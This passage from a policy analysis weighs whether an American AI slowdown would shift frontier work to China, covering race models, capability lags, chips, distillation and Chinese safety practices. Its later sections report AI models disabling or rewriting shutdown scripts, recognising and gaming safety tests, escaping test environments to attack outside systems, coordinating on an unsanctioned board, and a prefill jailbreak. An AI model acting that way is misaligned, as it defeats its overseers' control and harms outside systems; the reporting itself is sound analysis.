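The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each. The first three columns of figures assume that all danger ends in both countries when one of them finishes the climb. The last column assumes that the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too.

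| Rule for the leader | Total | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total if follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute floors, 5% left for capability | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Safety floor | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% left for capability | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
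| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The pause for safety research does best in the first column, even though it uses up the entire lead. The follower has almost caught up when the leader restarts, but the leader then pulls away because its compute has quadrupled during the year and its research is much faster than the follower's. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calculates that a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In this scenario, the leader would still finish first if it waited 36 months while the follower kept going.

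That result depends on the follower being very weak. Its own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. If Chinese developers could do much more than that without American help, China would be ahead by the end of a year-long American pause, and the United States would find it harder to recover.

The foreign rival also limits how far the leader can slow down without losing its lead. If domestic companies coordinated and had no foreign rival, they would choose to spend only 0.06% of compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If they spent that little while the follower raced, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead, with safety spending unchanged, is 2.5%. The chance of catastrophe is then 57%, compared with 80% in an unrestrained race. In this scenario, a unilateral slowdown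 can reduce total risk even though the rival doesn't match it, which contradicts the last step of the leakage argument.

### Why a risk ceiling and a model lag backfire

The last two rules in the table support the leakage argument. Without a follower, a risk ceiling would reduce the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a model lag would reduce it to 68%. With the follower racing, the total chance of a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

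Timing explains the difference. Both rules allow fast progress at first and slow the leader late, when capability and the monthly hazard are high. The follower then draws close to the leader near the top of the capability scale, so the world has two very dangerous programmes for many months, and the follower's has less safety knowledge behind it. Compute floors slow the leader throughout, so more of the delay comes while both countries' systems are still fairly safe.

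The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite timing, with most of the slowdown coming late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research and each extra month is worth more. It considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options. It criticizes constant compute floors because most of the extra time they gain comes when AI systems are less capable.

Gan's numbers can't settle this disagreement because they are based on the assumption that a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. The group wants to wait mainly because it expects later research to produce more. It would also relax the ceiling if China sped up. The 97% figure therefore applies only if the ceiling is fixed and late safety research is no more productive than early research. If late research is much more productive, the extra knowledge could outweigh the danger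 of a follower catching up.

### When the leader's arrival does not end the danger

The low figure for the pause depends on first-arrival closure, Gan's term for the condition that once one country finishes, neither country's AI can any longer cause the catastrophe. Gan suggests that the winner might achieve this through a "defensive intervention" but doesn't model one. If Arbel and Tokson are right about what makes a lead permanent, first-arrival closure requires the leader to disable the other side or find a defence that protects everybody from the follower's AI.

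Under the alternative, independent closure, each country's programme remains dangerous until that country finishes. The chance of catastrophe is then 99% in the race and 94% with the year-long pause. The pause makes the leader's AI safer, but the follower still goes through the most dangerous stage with little safety knowledge.

Independent closure also changes which rule does best. The lowest figure in the last column, 67%, is for the leader that spends 0.85% of its compute on capability research. This leader takes 47 months to finish instead of 18, but the follower has little to copy, so it advances more slowly and has more time for its own safety research. If the leader can't protect the world from the follower's AI, finishing early helps less and giving the follower less to copy helps more.

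Under independent closure, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on the follower's own safety efforts. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, the chance of catastrophe is 62% with a pause and 94% in a race. If its research remains less productive but it adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the chance is 47% with a pause and again 94% in a race. A pause produces safety knowledge, and the world benefits much more if the follower uses it too.

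### What the numbers can support

Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which stressed its uncertainty about how fast AI would progress and how hard it would be to align. The example also supposes that regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month delay, under simplified conditions, produces that reduction.

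The model can't provide evidence that a pause makes AI safer, because Gan built that benefit into it. As Gan acknowledges in the companion paper, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model can still show how a racing follower changes the value of different rules, assuming that safety research works. Those comparisons deserve more weight than any single percentage from the model.

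Even the comparisons change with the inputs. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause begins in month 15 instead of at the start, and it leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. Racing leaves an 87% chance. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians of nine to 18 months for the climb, so 36 months is a slow case, but the group allows for much slower ones.

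Gan's model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever rule the leader follows, which matters especially for public opposition. The pause that succeeds in the model is a government order that stops capability research and redirects half of all compute to safety while construction continues. A campaign against data centres does nearly the opposite, since it slows the growth of compute and lets companies decide how to use what they have.

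If companies respond by protecting their sales, as MacCarthy and Klaus expect, the closest match in the table may be the pause in which the leader gives all its compute to customers. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is 71% and the leader loses its lead. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of public opposition, because Gan's leader restarts with four times its original compute. A leader would have less if towns had blocked construction, while the follower's compute kept growing. However, losing some compute is much milder than stopping completely.

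### How rivals react to a narrower gap

In Gan's model, the leader returns to its usual safety spending after a pause, even with the follower right behind. Earlier race models give reason to doubt this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

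If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to compete. With an advantage of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if enmity is 1 and 40% if enmity is 0.5. If a slowdown shrinks the advantage to 0.1, those chances rise to 90% and 80%.

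In this model, a leader whose advantage has disappeared would take no precautions. Gan's 29% therefore requires rules that still bind the leader after the restart, when its companies and government would have the strongest motive to abandon them. Armstrong and colleagues would reply that enmity also matters, so a slowdown that came with better relations could still make the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues' model exaggerates the effect of a small lead, because the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state slightly behind can still win. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners on safety, and the more safety both states choose. They become as reckless as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model only when a tiny advantage decides the race.

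The two models also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is at its highest, the race is more dangerous if all teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only when small advantages are highly decisive. In other races, public knowledge is safer because states that discover they are far apart compete less, although states that discover they are close cut safety drastically.

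The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and American officials, believing they were far behind, hurried to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

An American slowdown caused by public opposition would be hard to hide, since votes, court rulings and cancelled projects are public. That openness may do little harm if the United States is far ahead, but if the slowdown brings the countries close together, both will know it, and in the model both then take less care. How much less depends on whether a small lead would decide the outcome, and Arbel and Tokson disagree about that with people who talk of winning the race.

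Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that safety falls when the eventual loser contributes more of the danger, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions. Gan's independent closure includes a similar danger from the loser but assumes that safety efforts don't change, so it may understate the risk.

The follower's behaviour could change too, but the evidence is mixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of technology races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If so, letting such a follower catch up removes a restraint on it. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often if they were behind. If governments behave like the players, a follower might become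 more careful as it caught up, but a leader that slowed until it fell behind might become less careful. The players also responded to what their opponents had just done, so one side's restraint may influence the other's.

Rivals may also choose to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while the safe level of capability rises steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Their two main patterns are racing and pacing. Only racing is possible when the danger of exceeding the safe level is low, only pacing is possible when it is high, and both are possible in between. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safe level and waits until either the safe level or the follower catches up. The follower races until it catches up with the leader, and then both hold back, provided they aren't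 already too far above the safe level.

A leader in this model can rationally give up its whole lead, because the follower has its own reasons to stop when it reaches the same point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh study companies, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the second premise of the leakage argument, that rivals won't slow down to match, depends on how dangerous the rivals believe the technology is and on what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

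## How much Chinese progress depends on American models and chips

The leakage argument assumes that China would keep advancing if America slowed down, but that depends on where Chinese progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, training on the outputs of American models, espionage, and the use of American models as research assistants. They argue that the important question for anyone planning a slowdown is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if America slowed, which today's gap doesn't show.

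If American research paused, a Chinese company that learns from each new American model would slow down once new models stopped appearing. A company that relies on American chips could carry on through the pause for as long as it could get the chips.

### The lag in months

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when American models reached the best Chinese model's current level. Exact matches are rare because companies release models weeks or months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the choice of match biases the result. Using a slightly stronger American model makes the lag look too short, and using a slightly weaker one makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

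The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In data through December 2025, every model at the top of that index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For early 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. The four-month lag and the eight-point gap are compatible if the frontier had recently risen faster than usual. Faster progress at the frontier can therefore shorten the lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability.

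CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows its method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026.

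DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between this estimate and CAISI's. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, the DeepSeek model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it committed to its tests before it had the results, so its estimate is more reliable than DeepSeek's.

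CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025 and about as well on cyber tasks as one from February 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of American models from February 2026 or November 2025, depending on the tasks.

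Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and prompted the Axios article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. It did much worse on the cybersecurity tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on about 20.

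| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 to 7 months |

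Other widely quoted figures are percentage gaps in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's annual AI Index found a gap of 2.7%, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries, because when both countries' models are close to the maximum score on a test, a difference of 3% can represent many months of progress.

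The lag may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens access to its chips and models.

### Spending and chips

The gap between American and Chinese AI companies is much wider in compute than in capability. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent more still. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). But Huawei can take over the Chinese market and still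 fall further behind Nvidia in the computing power it produces.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the total AI computing power Huawei produced in 2025 equaled 5% of Nvidia's, and that this figure will fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate is deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes that the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate for that year, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Since Huawei's chip output rises fivefold in this scenario, the estimate implies that Nvidia's computing power will grow at least 12.5-fold in two years, and more if Huawei's chips improve. The main obstacle for Huawei is manufacturing, because export controls keep the newest chip-making machines out of China and Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is limited to an older process.

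The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lower estimate. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and the United States to make 6.89 million, according to the Hudson Institute. Huawei's output would be between 1% and 2% of the American total. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress both support export controls, and their figures favour that policy. But Chinese executives describe the same shortage. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries may be "actually widening".

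Newly made Chinese chips provide only part of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. On current policy, that ratio is about six to one in 2027. This is far below the ratio of 50 to one that readers might infer from Huawei's 2%, mainly because Chinese firms also use many American chips.

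### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Besides buying American chips under licence, Chinese developers smuggle them, buy them through intermediaries, or rent computers in other countries that contain them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, collects several cases. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so renting them did not necessarily break the rules.

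The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, closed much of that gap in November 2026 with a rule meant to stop companies evading the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Four days after the rule took effect, the department added seven firms from the region to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

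Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew its licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 would be 12 to one instead of six to one. If American compute is the same in both cases, those routes supply about half the compute Chinese developers could use that year. For 2030, Rhodium estimates that the ratio under strict enforcement would be 17 to one if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five to one if it grows quickly.

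At a doubling time of nine months, losing half their compute would set Chinese developers back nine months. Only enforcing American chip controls would cause that loss, not public opposition to American data centres, and Washington can enforce those controls whether or not American companies slow down. Dependence on American chips therefore lets the United States slow China, but it does not tie Chinese progress to the pace of American research.

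### The data centres of Inner Mongolia

China has fewer chips than the United States but can build data centres more easily. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, they are replacing farms. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* contrasts the "smooth sailing" of Chinese AI firms with the opposition their American competitors face. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity almost quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second).

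That growth looks smaller beside expected American production. A B300 chip provides a little over two petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training. If the region's total is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals roughly 160,000 B300s, or about 2% of what the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce in 2026.

Local officials across China compete for such projects. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island. The county of Jiashan, near Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre. Some experts fear that this competition will leave the country with more data centres than it needs, and figures from Ulanqab partly support them. According to *Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026), developers have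 signed 109 projects worth over 700 billion yuan in one industrial zone there and have built 720,000 server racks, but only 460,000 of the racks, or 64%, are in operation. The other 36% aren't all surplus, because new racks often wait months for equipment and customers. But Zhang writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper that has no reason to exaggerate the idle share.

Data centre construction in China also raises problems that trouble American towns. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reports doubts about whether drought-prone Ulanqab has enough water, but construction has continued.

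American developers have chips but struggle to get sites and electricity, and Chinese developers have the opposite problem. As long as China is short of chips, building data centers faster in Inner Mongolia does little to help it take the lead if the United States slows down. Faster construction would matter much more if China made a large supply of chips or persuaded Washington to allow their sale, because thousands of powered racks would be ready for them.

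### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student gains many of the teacher's skills without the trial and error that produced them. DeepSeek did this openly, with its own R1 model as the teacher and Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, as the students. On a hard mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so the method works much worse when the student is very small.

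In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, alleging over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In June Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation, alleging 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

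Anthropic has a commercial interest in these allegations because it sells Claude in competition with much cheaper Chinese models. It also wants Congress to declare this kind of distillation illegal and the government to tighten chip controls, and the allegations support both requests. SCSP describes the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It includes no response from the companies to the distillation charge, though it notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips. It also warns that benchmark scores alone can't distinguish gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

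Some evidence of distillation comes from China itself. Anthropic's policy paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs distil to avoid building their own sources of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based on conversations with researchers in China, gives a similar reason. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the money. These accounts make it credible that Chinese labs distil, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts or show how much distillation improved the models.

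The counts suggest that distillation mattered more to some companies than others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude (a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word). That would be more than enough for distillation, since developers have distilled R1 with only about 4 billion. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected little more than 1 billion tokens, which is unlikely to explain much of its progress.

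Experts disagree about how much distillation helps. A writer for Epoch AI considers it the most promising shortcut for a company with little compute, and guesses that it can cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold. That isn't enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also can't put a company ahead of the one whose model it distills, whereas new ideas could.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that losing American models would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, meaning that it trains on their outputs. In Beren's view, distillation from American models only gives a Chinese model a good start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check and learns from its successes. DeepSeek showed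 with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason this way without examples from a teacher, although less efficiently. Chinese labs could also pay human experts to write examples, as American labs do, but they copy models because it costs less.

Beren and Epoch AI reach different conclusions, but both accept that distillation saves compute and that much of a model's ability has to come from reinforcement learning. Losing the saving would be an inconvenience for a lab with plenty of compute, but it could mean a long delay for one with a tenth of its competitors' compute. If, for example, distillation saves two-thirds of the compute a Chinese lab would otherwise need, the lab would need three times as much without it. At a doubling time of nine months, getting that much would take log₂(3) × 9 ≈ 14 months, though better algorithms would shorten the wait. Anthropic, which expects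 more from a crackdown than Beren does, predicts an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the government stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

### Would China slow down too?

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers who depended on their models would slow only gradually, because they could keep distilling the models already released. Chinese developers who didn't depend on American models would keep their pace and overtake the American ones.

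The steady lag of the past few years could arise whether or not Chinese developers depend on American models. A follower that copies each American model some months after its release would lag steadily, but so would an independent developer with less compute, as long as both countries' compute grew at the same rate. An Epoch AI analysis favours the second explanation, suggesting that the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has.

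DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to distinguish dependence on American models from independent progress. In September 2023 the best Chinese models were about 26 points behind on Epoch's index, according to SCSP. R1 cut the gap to about three points in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI released o1, but by November the gap had widened to about nine. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning produced much of R1's gain. Even if o1 only showed DeepSeek that the approach worked, that would still count as dependence for the leakage argument, because American companies would provide no more such demonstrations during a pause. R1 counts against dependence only if DeepSeek would have built it at about the same time without o1.

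Hacking skills provide a rough test of how much Chinese models gain from distillation. Safeguards on the public versions of American models block much of this work, so a Chinese developer can collect fewer examples of it than of, say, web design. If distillation were the main source of Chinese gains, Chinese models should be further behind in cyber than in other fields. Kimi K3 fits that prediction, since it was near the top in front-end coding and far behind in cyberattacks. But CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in cyber, which contradicts it.

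Better data could help show whether Chinese labs depend on American models or are progressing independently but more slowly. The most direct measure would be the share of Chinese gains that appear only after an American model has achieved the same gain. A high share wouldn't prove dependence, because a slower independent developer would also come second almost every time. Researchers would also need to know when the Chinese work began. If a lab's papers and training runs show that it was pursuing a method before the American release, the release probably wasn't necessary. Chinese inventions are also evidence of independence, and DeepSeek has produced several techniques that make models cheaper to train and run.

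Models that companies withhold from the public provide a natural experiment in how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected partners. Developers without access to a model can't distil it, so any extra time Chinese developers take to match withheld models, compared with public ones of similar strength, would show how much access to outputs matters.

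The restrictions of November 2026 will provide another test, though they affect compute while American companies are also trying to block distillation. Comparing Chinese labs could help separate the two effects. If MiniMax and Alibaba fall behind others with similar amounts of compute, the likely cause is the loss of outputs from American models. If the labs that rented chips abroad fall behind instead, compute was the tighter limit. In that case the controls would be slowing China, and an American slowdown without controls would slow it much less.

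## Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

A slowdown that pushes frontier work to China does net harm only if the work is more dangerous there, and the lower the leakage rate, the more dangerous it has to be. People who believe it is more dangerous there may mean that Chinese developers protect less well against accidents and loss of control, that they protect less well against misuse by customers, or that the Chinese state would put powerful AI to bad use. Safety tests can help settle the first two claims, but they provide little evidence about how a government would use a system that obeys it.

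### What companies publish

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Overall scores can run from 0 to 4.3. The table omits Europe's Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
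| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, although xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. The gap is widest in risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders test a model before release. It almost disappears in the current harms category, where the letter grades convert to an average of about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones.

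The experts relied mostly on public documents and on a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). So a company that tested thoroughly in private would still get a poor grade.

Chinese companies publish few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and nine of those had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). An average over five years may understate what the companies now do for their best models.

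DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the Index came out. On December 3, 2026 it released a 12-page policy summary covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy ranks each new model against its competitors, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains. In each field of risk, a model falls into one of three tiers:

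- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish their weights once they pass the usual safety tests.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but trail the best closed ones. They need further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if tests show a comfortable margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

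An ethics committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own departments must approve the release of weights for models at L2 and above. DeepSeek also has to test these models without the filters that protect its online service, because the filters don't come with the download.

Ranking models against competitors makes sense because a new model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But it means a reckless release by another company relaxes the requirements for DeepSeek's next model. American companies have also made their promises depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone when a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some cited their competitors' behaviour.

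### Accidents and loss of control

Two Chinese safety groups have tested whether DeepSeek's models resist shutdown. Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when told to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests. In November, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

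American models have done the same. Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments differ too much to compare the rates.

Such tests are also becoming less reliable. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

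Accidents in 2026 give little reason to think American developers have their systems under control. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta had a similar breach, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

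Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also escaped from a British government test environment. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed that its new M4 model could break out of an isolated test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax then strengthened its defences.

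The known American incidents are more serious, but they don't prove that American developers are more careless. American models are better at hacking, and a company's record doesn't show incidents it never disclosed. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk American developers debate. If it isn't, China's record is cleaner because its models are weaker, and it would not stay cleaner if China took the lead.

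The American incidents still weaken the leakage argument, because a slowdown removes more risk when the work at home is more dangerous. At a leakage rate of 40%, if a unit of frontier work carries a 1% risk in America, the same work must carry more than a 2.5% risk in China for the slowdown to do net harm. If the American risk is 10%, the Chinese risk must exceed 25%. The safety grades and shutdown tests don't measure these risks. For example, a company with a third of Anthropic's score isn't necessarily three times as likely to cause a disaster.

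### Misuse by customers

The evidence that Chinese models are less safe is stronger for misuse. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Newer Chinese models refuse direct requests for harmful help much more reliably. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked Moonshot's model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied only 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. A company can stop users from doing this if it keeps the model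 on its own servers, but not if they can download a copy.

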